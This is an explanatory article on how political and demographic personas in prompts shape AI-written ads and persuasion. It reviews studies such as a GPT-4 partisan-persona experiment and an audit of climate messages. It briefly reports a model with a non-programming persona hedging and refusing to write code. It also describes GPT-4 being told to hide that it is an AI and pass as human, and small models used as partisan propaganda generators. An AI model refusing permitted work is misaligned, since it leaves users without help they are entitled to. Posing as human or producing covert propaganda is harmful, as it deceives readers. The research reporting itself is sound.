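# Political and Demographic Personas in Prompts for AI-Written Persuasion and Advertising

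## What it means to put an identity in a prompt

A persona prompt is an instruction to a language model that includes a social or political identity. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. People who use them for advertising, fundraising or political campaigns often add an identity to the prompt so that the text sounds as if a certain kind of person wrote it, or so that it suits a certain kind of reader.

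Suppose a bank's marketing department types "Write a short message that encourages people to open a savings account." That prompt contains no identity. If the department adds "You are a retired schoolteacher" at the beginning, the model will probably write in the first person, perhaps about a pension and a lifelong habit of saving. If it instead adds "for retired schoolteachers" at the end, the model is more likely to address the reader as "you" and focus on making a pension last.

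Real prompts of this kind can be even shorter. In *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) asked ChatGPT for a slogan for a savings product "targeting any individual", and one of the hundred or so results was "Save Smarter, Achieve More!" When they changed "any individual" to "a male individual", the results included "Savings made easy, man-style!" For "a female individual", they included "Savings made beautiful. Empowering women, one dollar at a time!" These are single examples from large batches, so they don't show what the model usually produces.

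### Writer and reader

A prompt can give the model an author persona, which is the identity it should write as, or an audience description, which is the identity of the reader it should write for. A generic message is one on the same subject written from a prompt with neither, and it serves as the comparison.

The survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction between role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and personalization, where it belongs to the user. Advertising does not quite fit this scheme, because the user is the marketer and the ad's reader is someone else who never sees the prompt.

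People confuse author and audience personas partly because "persona" has two meanings. Marketers have long used it for an imagined customer, while AI researchers mostly use it for a character the model plays. Instructions can be ambiguous too, since "write a Republican message about energy" could mean a message by a Republican or one for Republicans. A single prompt can also contain both kinds of persona. The template in *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation* (2026) casts the model as a writer of concise, persuasive messages, with no social identity, and then lists the audience's gender, age group and US region. Adding the line "You are a mother from the same region" would give the prompt an author persona as well.

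An experiment in which GPT-4 writes as a Democrat or a Republican tests an author persona, so its results may not hold for messages addressed to Democrats or Republicans.

### How a model can respond to an identity at all

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text by many people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that a speaker's traits, values and style stay fairly constant from one document to the next, so a model that can infer who is speaking can better predict what follows. The words "a devout rural voter" in a prompt then work as a clue about the speaker, making some continuations more likely and others less likely without anyone having to write a rule about rural voters.

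Developers then train the model further, rewarding helpful and accurate answers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe this later training as refining one character, the Assistant, among the many that the model has learned to simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. In their account, an author persona calls up a different character, while an audience description keeps the Assistant as the writer and changes only whom it addresses.

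A model probably also draws on different training text for the two kinds of prompt. Text by retired teachers is the best guide to writing as one, while the best guide to writing *to* them is brochures, appeals and advertisements, including their clichés. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) points out that training text contains a good deal of persuasive language, which models can learn to mimic, and that a description of the reader can change what a model writes.

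An identity therefore brings in more than the prompt states. Another survey, *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), says that demographic role-play draws on statistical stereotypes in the model. In an example from outside advertising, *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) found that a persona with a non-programming job led one leading model to hedge and decline to write code, although the prompt didn't instruct it to. A comparably capable model from another family showed almost none of this behavior.

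Later training changes persona effects unevenly across models and attributes. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models before and after this training. The average strength of persona effects afterwards ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the earlier level. In OLMo-3, the first stage of later training strengthened persona effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, yet the differences between genders shrank in all three kinds of task. These were small models choosing between two fixed answers, which is very different from writing an advertisement. Still, the unevenness is a reason not to assume that a finding about age will hold for gender, or that a finding about one model will hold for another.

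### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers test how an identity affects a message with an identity swap test, in which they change only the identity in the prompt or advertisement and compare the results. Zhou and colleagues changed exactly one attribute value between otherwise identical prompts. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses only identities that fill a single token, the smallest unit of text a model handles, so that nothing else in the prompt can shift. A model can give a different answer each time, so a fair test of free-form writing also needs many messages per identity.

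Swapping "women" for "men" in a prompt can show that the two sets of messages differ, but not which set departs from what the model would have written anyway. For that, the researcher also needs a generic message, written without a named identity. The generic message is useful for comparison, but it is not neutral. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) had chatbots recommend universities and neighborhoods to users who revealed their race openly, indirectly or not at all. When the request contained no sign of race, the recommended places had about the same share of White students and residents as those recommended to users who said they were White.

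It is also useful to test a third version of the message, tailored to the wrong reader. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had GPT-4.5 write short donation appeals for cancer charities. The generic and tailored prompts were identical except for one added request, to "tailor the tone, language, and message" to a profile such as young, female, religious and left-wing. Every participant saw generic posts, posts tailored to their own profile and posts tailored to somebody unlike them. In the second of two experiments, readers gave the generic posts an average of 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, the correctly tailored posts 4.93 and the mismatched posts 4.55. The model had plainly written differently for different people, but its posts were rated no higher than generic ones even when they were tailored to the right reader.

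### Tailoring or stereotype

A difference between two messages is not necessarily a fault. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) note that the US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that treats the sexes alike when discussing the draft is wrong. They reviewed 37 sets of questions that test language models for bias and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They also distinguish questions of fact and value from associations, such as which jobs a model links with "woman".

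That distinction yields a workable test for messages. Each difference that the swap turned up should be supported by a fact about the group that bears on the subject, or by something the client asked for. The message should also make sense to a member of the group who does not fit the usual picture. US law lets people aged 50 and over pay extra into retirement accounts, so a savings message that mentions this to older readers passes. "Savings made beautiful" fails because nothing about women's saving supports it. A slogan about rebuilding a nest egg, which Yilmaz and Ashqar obtained for divorced customers, partly passes, because the prompt mentioned the divorce but the model added the idea that the customers had lost savings.

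Associations with a group can affect a chatbot's answer even when the prompt states no identity. Kantharuban and colleagues varied only the dialect of a request, keeping the worries about cost the same and the grades similar. The chatbots emphasized lenient admissions more for Hispanic users and part-time work more for Black users.

A true group average can mislead as well. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, define stereotyping as applying a group's prototype to a person regardless of evidence about that person. They gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 real survey respondents and asked them to predict each respondent's answers to questions about values. The profiles made the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 slightly more accurate on average, raising their correlation with the real answers from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 80.8% of the respondents, the model's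 answers were closer to the middle of their group than their own answers were. The figure was about 50% when the researchers substituted the answers of another real member of the group. Part of this is unavoidable, because someone who knows only a person's age, education and occupation has little but the group's average to go on. A model given a marketer's one-line audience description is in the same position.

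A stricter rule allows adaptation only on request, as *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) does in its tests of models that respond to speech. This rule suits a conversation with an assistant but is hard to apply to advertising, where the advertiser makes the request and the reader has no say.

### Why anyone expects it to persuade

Two ideas much older than language models motivate the practice. The main reason for using an author persona is the similarity hypothesis, which holds that people are more easily persuaded by someone who resembles them. The value-framing hypothesis, that an argument works better when it appeals to values the audience already has, is a reason for using an audience description. For example, a campaigner might defend the same limit on pollution to one audience as fairness to poor neighborhoods and to another as care for God's creation.

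At least one careful test found little or no persuasive benefit from matching a speaker's demographics to the listener's. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, pooled eight experiments with 6,139 observations, mostly on doorstep canvassing. Of the academics and campaign workers they surveyed, 80% expected canvassers to persuade better when they shared the voter's race. The estimated gain was 0.007 standard deviations, against roughly 0.10 for the canvassing itself, and the data ruled out a gain above about 0.06. One explanation is that conversation makes people think, so they attend more to the argument than to the speaker. An advertisement that gets two seconds of attention might work differently, but its readers, unlike a voter meeting a canvasser, know only what the text reveals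 about the writer.

Caffier and colleagues cite studies of value framing in which people found donation appeals more persuasive when the appeals matched their values. A persona prompt such as "women over 65" names a group but no values, so the model has to guess the values from the group, which can introduce stereotypes.

### Four things a study can measure

Researchers can measure four things. The first is the text itself: its words and themes, sentence length and reading difficulty. A computer can analyse these in thousands of messages without any readers. The second is readers' ratings of how convincing a message seems. The third is the attitude effect, the percentage-point difference in support for a position between people who read the message and a control group. The fourth is behaviour and delivery, meaning whether people donate, click or vote, and whom a platform shows the advertisement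 to. Delivery happens before any reader reacts, so researchers cannot measure it in an experiment where they choose who sees each message.

An effect on one of these measures does not establish an effect on the others. In the second experiment by Caffier and colleagues, correct tailoring did not raise the ratings of posts by either the model or human writers. But donations rose from 11.1% of a ten-cent bonus for generic posts to 13.7% for tailored ones, with model and human posts combined. The reverse also happens. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they gave. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) found that readers rated tailored messages as more persuasive, but none of the three attitude trials then available showed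 a significant advantage for them.

Attitudes seem to be a better stand-in for behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compares results within 317 studies and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

Messages can differ in wording without differing in effect. In an invented example, a campaign for free school meals has a model write 100 generic messages and 100 addressed to parents. Words about family appear in 20 of the generic messages and 60 of those addressed to parents. The odds that a message contains such words are therefore 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the generic set and 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the set for parents. Dividing 1.5 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 6, where 1 would mean the words were equally common in both sets.

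The campaign then splits 3,000 parents at random into three equal groups. Support for free meals is 50% among those who read nothing, 54% among those who read a generic message and 54% among those who read a message for parents. Both messages have an attitude effect of 4 points, so tailoring produced no measurable gain. But with 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the two messages is slightly more than plus or minus 4 points. The result is therefore compatible with tailoring having no effect or doubling the effect of the message. The campaign would need about 19,000 parents in each group to reduce the margin to one point.

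## GPT-4 writing as a Democrat or a Republican

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most direct tests of an author persona in politics. In late 2023, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 write short arguments as a partisan Democrat or a partisan Republican and showed them to nearly 5,000 Americans. On average, the persona made the arguments little or no more persuasive. GPT-4 may not have taken on the persona, or it may have done so without this affecting readers. Studies of other models help distinguish between these explanations.

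### Whether a model takes on a political identity

One way to check is to give the model a questionnaire. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) used the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. Seven downloadable models answered it while playing 200,000 invented people, such as a French filmmaker or a Sri Lankan athletics coach. The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each description and measured how far the answers moved.

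The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction. The three largest moved 4.7 to 5.6 points right on economics and 6.9 to 7.2 points towards authority. Under the left-libertarian label, the same three moved only 0.9 to 1.8 points left and 1.9 to 2.4 points towards liberty, probably partly because all the models already answered mostly from the left-libertarian quarter of the compass and had less far to go. Three of the four small models moved right on economics instead of left under this label. Qwen2.5-7B moved 2.8 points right, further than the 1.6 points it moved under the right-authoritarian label. In a brief check, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 moved in broadly similar directions.

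A persona also changes how a model judges other people's rhetoric. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, had six small models play a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and rate how likely they were to endorse real tweets about the war in Ukraine, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5. For tweets that used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the average was about 2.1 for the typical user, 2.4 for the left-leaning one and 3.4 for the right-leaning one. For tweets without these techniques, both partisan personas averaged about 3.4. The gap between left and right was about half as large for news article excerpts that used the same techniques.

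These ratings show that a word or two in the prompt can change a model's reaction a good deal, but the study has no ratings from real left- and right-leaning users to check whether the reaction is realistic. The researchers balanced the tweets by technique but not by political slant, so the right-leaning persona may have been responding to whom the tweets attacked as much as to their tone.

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested four models small enough to run on an ordinary but powerful computer. Each was given eight personas that combined an ideology with a manner, such as far right and sarcastic. The models wrote 11,520 replies to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Another model then scored how well each reply fitted its persona in style, tone and political stance. The median score was between 4.1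 and 4.3 out of 5.

The personas became more pronounced in an argument. When the models answered a counter-argument instead of the original post, their average scores for keeping to the ideology rose from 3.4–3.7 to 3.9–4.1, on a scale with a maximum of 4.6. Among far-left and far-right personas, the share of replies that the judging model counted as extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%. No human rated the replies, and the judge was a version of one of the four models that wrote them. It gave that model's replies the lowest scores for keeping to the ideology, so it doesn't seem to have favored its own work, but people may not find the personas as convincing as it did.

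### Keeping the side of the argument fixed

A persona usually changes what a message argues as well as how it sounds. A model writing about taxes as a Republican will probably argue for lowering them. If Republican readers like the message, they may be responding to its position rather than its voice.

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) describe five-turn debates in which one model played a user with a given political orientation and tried to persuade another model. In Persona mode, the user's politics decided which side the model took. In Argument mode, the researchers assigned the side, so a left-wing and a right-wing user could both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it extends the power of the state.

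In Persona mode, the listening models were 36.5 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one, after statistical adjustment. In Argument mode, the gap was 13.6 points. Well over half of the apparent effect of the speaker's identity disappeared, although users in Argument mode also worked from prepared arguments. The audience consisted of Qwen and Llama models, so the figures don't measure how voters would respond, but experiments on voters can also mistake other differences for an effect of the speaker's identity.

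The study also shows that a model can express a political identity through something other than the position it argues for. The researchers generated arguments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and human checkers correctly identified the intended orientation in 92% of a sample of 100.

### Nine groups of readers

Hackenburg and colleagues fixed the side each message argued. They chose three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to global pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 argued for and against each one as a Democrat, as a Republican and with no persona. Eight professional political consultants also wrote arguments for and against. These four sources and two sides gave eight kinds of message, and a control group that read nothing was the ninth condition.

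The researchers recruited 2,454 Democrats and 2,501 Republicans through two online survey platforms and randomly assigned them to the conditions. Each person outside the control group read three messages, one per issue. All three were by the same kind of author, and they were either all for or all against the statements. After each message, participants answered four questions about their support for the statement, and the researchers turned the answers into a 100-point scale. The researchers had registered their main comparisons in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

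Supporting vaccine mandates is a position of the American left, while calling elections rigged and supporting deportations are positions of the right. Any figure that combines the "for" or "against" results across the three issues therefore mixes left-wing and right-wing positions.

Each of the eight conditions with messages used three per issue, for a total of 72, of which the consultants wrote 18. The paper's total of 81 includes nine for the control group, which read no messages.

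### The instruction to GPT-4

A system message is a standing instruction that a model receives before the request. In the persona conditions, the system message instructed GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a "partisan American Democrat" or "partisan American Republican", and to argue for the given position even if that party would normally reject it. It banned open references to liberals and conservatives, and party cues that would reveal the identity. The request was for an argument of around 187 words, the average length of the consultants' messages.

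The results are harder to interpret because the system message also told GPT-4 to select the arguments that such a partisan "would find persuasive", which describes a reader. The prompt therefore combines an author persona with something close to an audience description. The researchers expected similarity and value framing to work together, but if the persona had succeeded, their design could not have shown which of the two was responsible.

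The ban on party cues makes sense because party labels are persuasive in themselves, and including one would have mixed its effect with that of the rest of the message. The ban also removed the clearest way for readers to recognize a writer from their own party.

For the generic messages, GPT-4 received the same request, but the system message told it only to hide that it was an AI and to try to pass as human. According to the paper's methods section, the ban on party cues applied in every condition, but the printed prompt for the generic messages doesn't contain it. The persona and generic prompts therefore differ in several instructions. Comparing the Democrat and Republican personas is a proper identity swap test, because their prompts differ only in the name of the party.

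### Little gain from a matching persona

A persona matches when it belongs to the same party as the reader. When GPT-4 argued for the statements, readers of matched personas ended up 1.71 points more supportive than readers of mismatched ones (p = 0.112). When it argued against the statements, readers of matched personas ended up 0.58 points less supportive (p = 0.600). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if matching had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

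All these numbers measure support for the statement, so a message against it succeeds by lowering support. A figure of −0.58 therefore means that the matched persona was very slightly *more* persuasive.

Messages from a matched persona in favor of a statement left readers 1.23 points more favorable to it than generic messages did (p = 0.258). Matched messages against a statement were less persuasive than generic ones, leaving readers 1.28 points more favorable to the statement (p = 0.244).

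The table reverses the signs for messages against the statements, so that a positive number always means that the matched persona persuaded better.

| Position GPT-4 argued | Matched persona against mismatched persona | Matched persona against no persona |
|---|---|---|
| For the statements, all issues | +1.71 (p = 0.112) | +1.23 (p = 0.258) |
| Against the statements, all issues | +0.58 (p = 0.600) | −1.28 (p = 0.244) |
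| Elections are rigged | +4.26 (p < 0.001) | +2.55 (p = 0.024) |
| Elections are not rigged | −0.55 (p = 0.693) | −2.44 (p = 0.086) |
| For deportations | +1.21 (p = 0.371) | +1.48 (p = 0.307) |
| Against deportations | −1.41 (p = 0.316) | −1.06 (p = 0.294) |
| For vaccine mandates | −0.34 (p = 0.828) | −0.34 (p = 0.835) |
| Against vaccine mandates | +3.69 (p < 0.001) | −0.33 (p = 0.841) |

The p-values imply a margin of error of slightly more than two points on each of the combined figures. The data are therefore compatible with a matched persona adding as much as 3.4 points to a generic message that argues for a statement. For messages arguing against one, a gain of more than about one point looks unlikely. Based on this experiment, a large advantage is improbable, but a small one is possible and could still be useful to a campaign in a close race.

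Two single-issue results meet a stricter threshold of p < 0.008, which the researchers used because testing six positions separately makes false positives more likely. A matched persona beat a mismatched one by 4.26 points when arguing that elections are rigged, and by 3.69 points when arguing against vaccine mandates.

Among these exceptions, the right-hand column shows that the matched persona did no better than the generic message on vaccine mandates, so the gap of 3.69 points came from the mismatched persona doing worse. Much the same happened with Caffier and colleagues' donation appeals. A marketer who compares only matched and mismatched messages could easily mistake the harm done by a mismatch for a benefit of matching.

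The matched persona showed some evidence of beating the generic message only when GPT-4 argued that elections are rigged, and that gain of 2.55 points misses the stricter threshold. When GPT-4 argued that elections are *not* rigged, the matched persona trailed the generic message by 2.44 points. The paper notes that the two effects are similar in size but does not mention that they run in opposite directions.

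The word "rigged" may explain some of this. A Democrat can call elections rigged because of gerrymandering or wealthy donors, while a Republican is more likely to mean fraudulent ballots. If GPT-4 made different accusations in its two roles, the messages argued for the same conclusion on different grounds, and readers may have responded to the accusation they already half believed. This is speculation, but all the messages are public, so others could check it.

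Matching helped at least a little for all three right-wing positions and for none of the three left-wing ones. This may be because GPT-4 with a persona was highly effective at persuading Democrats on issues they would normally oppose, which the researchers found in a supplementary analysis. With only six positions, the pattern could also be chance.

### Why the persona may have failed

Readers correctly identified the persona's party only 46% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 seldom came across as a member of the intended party, perhaps because it represents partisans' views inaccurately.

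Their design suggests a simpler explanation, that people may have looked at the position and ignored the voice. Each position had equal numbers of messages from the Democrat and Republican personas, and no message could carry a party label. Someone who went by the position alone, and took every argument for deportations to be a Republican's, would have been right about half the time, which is roughly the 46% score. However, the main text doesn't give the chance level, which depends on how many answers people could choose from.

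On either reading, the experiment was a weak test of the similarity hypothesis, because similarity presumably persuades only readers who notice it. It better tested whether the arguments and phrases that GPT-4 associates with a party persuade that party's supporters without being labeled as that party's.

The researchers' other explanation is stereotyping. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can lead it to express only a group's most common opinion instead of the group's range of opinions. GPT-4's Republican persona might then have been a caricature that put real Republicans off. This would fit the stereotyping that Zhong and colleagues measured in GPT-5.1, but the experiment did not measure stereotyping in the messages. If caricature had a strong effect, messages from matched personas should also have done clearly worse than generic ones, but none of the differences in that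 direction is significant.

Two other possibilities deserve as much weight. People may care less about similarity than campaigners assume, as Broockman and colleagues found for door-to-door canvassers. And GPT-4 may already pick strong arguments without a persona, which would leave a persona little to improve.

Suspicion of AI is a weaker explanation for why a persona failed to improve on GPT-4's generic writing. When asked to choose the likely author from eight options, participants picked an AI language model more than 22% of the time, and those who had read only the consultants' messages picked it 25% of the time. Such suspicion may have weakened every kind of message, not just those written with a persona.

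### GPT-4 against eight consultants

The comparison with professional consultants suggests that GPT-4's writing was already strong without a persona. With a matched persona, GPT-4 beat the consultants by 4.24 points when arguing for the statements (p < 0.001) and by a non-significant 1.08 points when arguing against them. Without a persona, it still led by 3.01 points when arguing for them (p = 0.006) and 2.35 points when arguing against them (p = 0.032).

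The advantage appeared only on right-wing positions. With a matched persona, GPT-4 led the consultants by 6.69 points on rigged elections, 4.88 on support for deportations and 5.94 on opposition to vaccine mandates. On the three left-wing positions, it was about level with them.

All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. The consultants' right-wing messages were about as long as their left-wing ones, which the researchers offer as evidence of equal effort. But length is a poor measure of effort, and a Democrat who tries hard may still argue weakly for deportation. The comparison is fairer on left-wing positions, where GPT-4 matched the consultants. Even there, it may favor GPT-4, because consultants often work in teams over weeks or months and may be more used to writing slogans and speeches than 187-word arguments.

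### How much three messages can show

The experiment had nearly 5,000 readers but only three messages per issue in each condition. Adding readers gives a more precise estimate of how well those three messages worked, but much less information about what the prompt would produce on another day. The paper describes statistical models that allow for variation between readers but mentions no similar allowance for variation between messages. Its p-values may therefore be too small for conclusions about a new batch of messages.

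This problem affects the two main comparisons differently. Every persona message counted as matched for one party's readers and as mismatched for the other's, so a well-written message raised both averages. Messages that happened to suit one party could still distort the comparison between matched and mismatched messages. Differences in quality don't cancel out in the comparison with generic messages, because one unusually good generic argument about elections would have made both personas look worse on that issue.

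The researchers list other reasons why a persona might do better in practice. A campaign could generate many versions, test them and keep the best. A campaign, or a covert operation that rewrites news articles with partisan instructions, could also display its party openly. Most Americans had already made up their minds on the three issues, which limits how much any message could persuade them. Party is also only one fact about a reader, so the experiment cannot show what tailoring to richer personal data would achieve. The effect could also be smaller in practice, because participants answered immediately after reading, when an effect is likely to be largest.

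### When people know the source's politics

In experiments published in 2026, researchers told people something about a chatbot's politics instead of leaving them to infer it from the writing. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

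Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read an even-handed notice that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that the training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read this too, along with true statements about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party. Altman has given money to both sides, so the researchers could write a truthful warning for either.

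Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the group that saw the blank screen, by 0.93 in the group with the lighter partisan warning, and by 0.86 in the group with the fuller one. The warnings therefore made the conversation 23% and 28% less persuasive, respectively. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1% under the fuller warning. The even-handed notice made almost no difference, so the loss of persuasion came from the suggestion that the chatbot favored the other party, not from the mere mention of bias.

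The transcripts give some idea of why. People who had seen the fuller warning wrote more and argued back more, and they were not noticeably more dismissive. If they had merely discounted a source they distrusted, they might have written less and been more dismissive.

GPT-4.1 had the same instructions in every group, so the warning itself must have caused the difference. This makes the ban on party cues in Hackenburg and colleagues' prompt look important, since a political identity that readers know about can matter even if one conveyed only through style does not. The comparison is limited, however, because the warnings described a biased product rather than a partisan author and concerned only the opposing party. The experiment does not show that a chatbot known to favor the reader's own party would persuade better than a neutral one.

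In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to each choose a political issue and write down their position on it. Participants then discussed the issue for up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that represented either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers varied party and position separately, which would have been very hard to do with human partners because a person's party usually indicates much of what they think.

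None of the chatbots in this experiment had a detectable effect on people's own positions, including the fellow partisan who disagreed, which the similarity hypothesis predicts should be especially persuasive. Some did affect how people felt about the parties. The researchers measured how much warmer each person felt towards their own party than towards the other, with both rated from 0 to 100. Compared with talking to an agreeing chatbot from one's own party, talking to an agreeing one from the other party narrowed this gap by 5.3 points, and talking to a disagreeing one from one's own party narrowed it by 3.1. The disagreeing chatbot did so mainly by reducing people's warmth towards their own party.

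When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, the only difference that remained was that people who had talked with a disagreeing ally still thought their own party stood further from them on the issue. Every group had a conversation, so the study cannot show how any of the chatbots compares with no contact. Some participants misjudged which side their chatbot was on, and the effects were somewhat larger among those who got it right.

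Newer models and a plainer instruction produced a much bigger change in opinion. The 2026 version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, by Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), includes an experiment in which 1,523 Americans answered questions about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before most of their answers, they spoke for three minutes with a model such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Grok 4.3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told some models to argue one side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

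Telling a model to argue a side moved people's choices 10.6 percentage points further towards that side than a natural conversation did. Natural conversations had no detectable effect (an estimated −0.2 points). The instruction gave the model a position but no social identity. The 10.6 points are not directly comparable with the one or two points for GPT-4's personas, because this experiment used conversations and a choice between support and opposition, while the GPT-4 experiment used single messages and a 100-point scale. Still, the side to argue was the most effective part of the prompt, and Hackenburg and colleagues gave GPT-4 a side in every condition, with or without a persona.

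People moved 6.1 points less when a model argued against their own party's side than when it argued for it, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted about equal movement. The difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests only when all the conversations were pooled, and an earlier pilot had found a difference in the opposite direction, so the researchers want the result replicated before treating it as established.

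The result is also in tension with GPT-4's success in persuading Democrats on issues they would normally oppose. The older messages came from models playing a partisan and the newer conversations did not, but the topics, models and format also differed. The newer experiment also gave people no information about the model's politics. They may have resisted because they simply disagreed with its arguments, or because they inferred from those arguments that it belonged to the other side.

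## Climate messages written for men, women and four age groups

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how GPT-4's partisan messages affected readers, but not how the persona changed the wording. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) studied wording without testing the messages on readers. Three models wrote short messages about energy for men and women in four age groups, and Islam compared the messages using word lists and automatic classifiers. The prompts all described the audience without assigning the model an author persona.

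Islam concludes that the models wrote more assertively for men and more warmly for women and older people, and that adding detail to the prompt widened these gaps. Some evidence supports the gender difference, but the evidence on age is much weaker. The audit never directly tested whether adding detail widened the gaps.

### The prompts and the messages

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1. Islam prompted them to write 50-word messages, each encouraging a group such as "Senior (65+), Male" to adopt one of two positions. Each prompt defined "pro-energy" as support for oil, gas, coal and fracking, and "clean-energy" as support for renewable sources. The other age groups were 18–24, 25–44 and 45–64. Islam took the age groups from an earlier study of real climate advertisements on Facebook, *Post-hoc Study of Climate Microtargeting on Social Media Ads with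 LLMs* (2024).

Combining two genders, four age groups and two positions gave 16 basic prompts. Each of the three models wrote one message for each prompt, for a total of 48. A second set of prompts added a theme, such as patriotism or the environment, and a region of the United States. Each model wrote 440 messages from this set, 220 for each gender and 110 for each age group, so the three models wrote 1,320 in total.

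Some messages read like parodies of their audience. Llama wrote a call for men aged 45 to 64 in the Northeast to "roar like lions" for clean energy, and wrote "let's paws for a greener future!" for women over 65 in the same region. GPT-4o wrote to older men that oil and gas would bring "comfort in every season", and to young women that on clean energy "your voice can drive change". Neither pair is an identity swap test, because both differ in age as well as gender, and the second also differs in the position argued.

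In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 to argue against a carbon tax, changing only the gender of the audience. The version for women mentioned "making ends meet for your family" and single mothers, while the version for men warned of "job losses in male-dominated industries". Both arguments have some basis in fact, since most single parents are women and most coal miners are men, but they have little relevance to some of the people they target, such as women without children and male nurses.

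Llama also seems to have misinterpreted "pro-energy" in some of Islam's prompts. The prompts defined it as support for fossil fuels, but in one message Llama told women over 65 that its benefits include "mobility and reduced fatigue", and in another it told young men that "pro-energy habits" would supercharge their lives. Both messages are about feeling energetic. If such messages are common, some comparisons of Llama's messages partly compare different subjects.

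Every prompt in the audit named a gender and an age group. Without generic messages for comparison, the audit can't show whether the models became more assertive for men or less assertive for women.

### Odds ratios from word counts

Islam's first measure is the odds ratio, calculated from counts of words instead of counts of messages. Suppose the messages for men contain 500 words, 25 of them of a certain kind, and the messages for women contain 600 words, 10 of them of that kind. A small constant, here 1, is added to each count so that the calculation still works when one set has no words of that kind.

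- The odds for men are (25 + 1) ÷ (475 + 1), or about 0.0546.
- The odds for women are (10 + 1) ÷ (590 + 1), or about 0.0186.
- The odds ratio is 0.0546 ÷ 0.0186, or about 2.93.

For the bare prompts, Islam counted words from nine lists, including "agentic" words (confident, determined, independent), "communal" words (caring, helpful, kind) and "personal" words about home and family. The totals in the formula include only the listed words in each set of messages. A ratio above 1 means that a kind of word made up a larger share of the listed words in messages for men than in messages for women.

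Agentic words were more typical of messages for men, with ratios of 4.03 for GPT-4o, 1.44 for Llama and 4.20 for Mistral. Words about home and family were more typical of messages for women, with ratios of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.43. Other results did not follow the stereotype. Words about ability, such as "smart" and "skill", had a ratio of 0.33 in GPT-4o's messages, so they were much more typical of messages for women.

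These ratios are large but come from very few words. Small whole-number word counts reproduce all 27 published gender ratios to two decimal places if the added constant was 0.5. If these counts are right, GPT-4o and Mistral each used four agentic words in their messages for men and one in their messages for women. A difference of two words in either set would have changed the result considerably.

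Llama used three agentic words for men and three for women. Its ratio is above 1 only because its messages for women contained more listed words overall, 22 against 16, so the three agentic words were a smaller share of the total. Islam's conclusion about women rests in large part on communal words, which appeared once in all 48 messages. The evidence from home and family words is a little stronger, with 14 in messages for women and 5 in messages for men across the three models.

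Islam acknowledges that this set is small and calls it a diagnostic baseline. The set could easily have been larger, because a model can answer the same bare prompt hundreds of times.

### Warmth words and age

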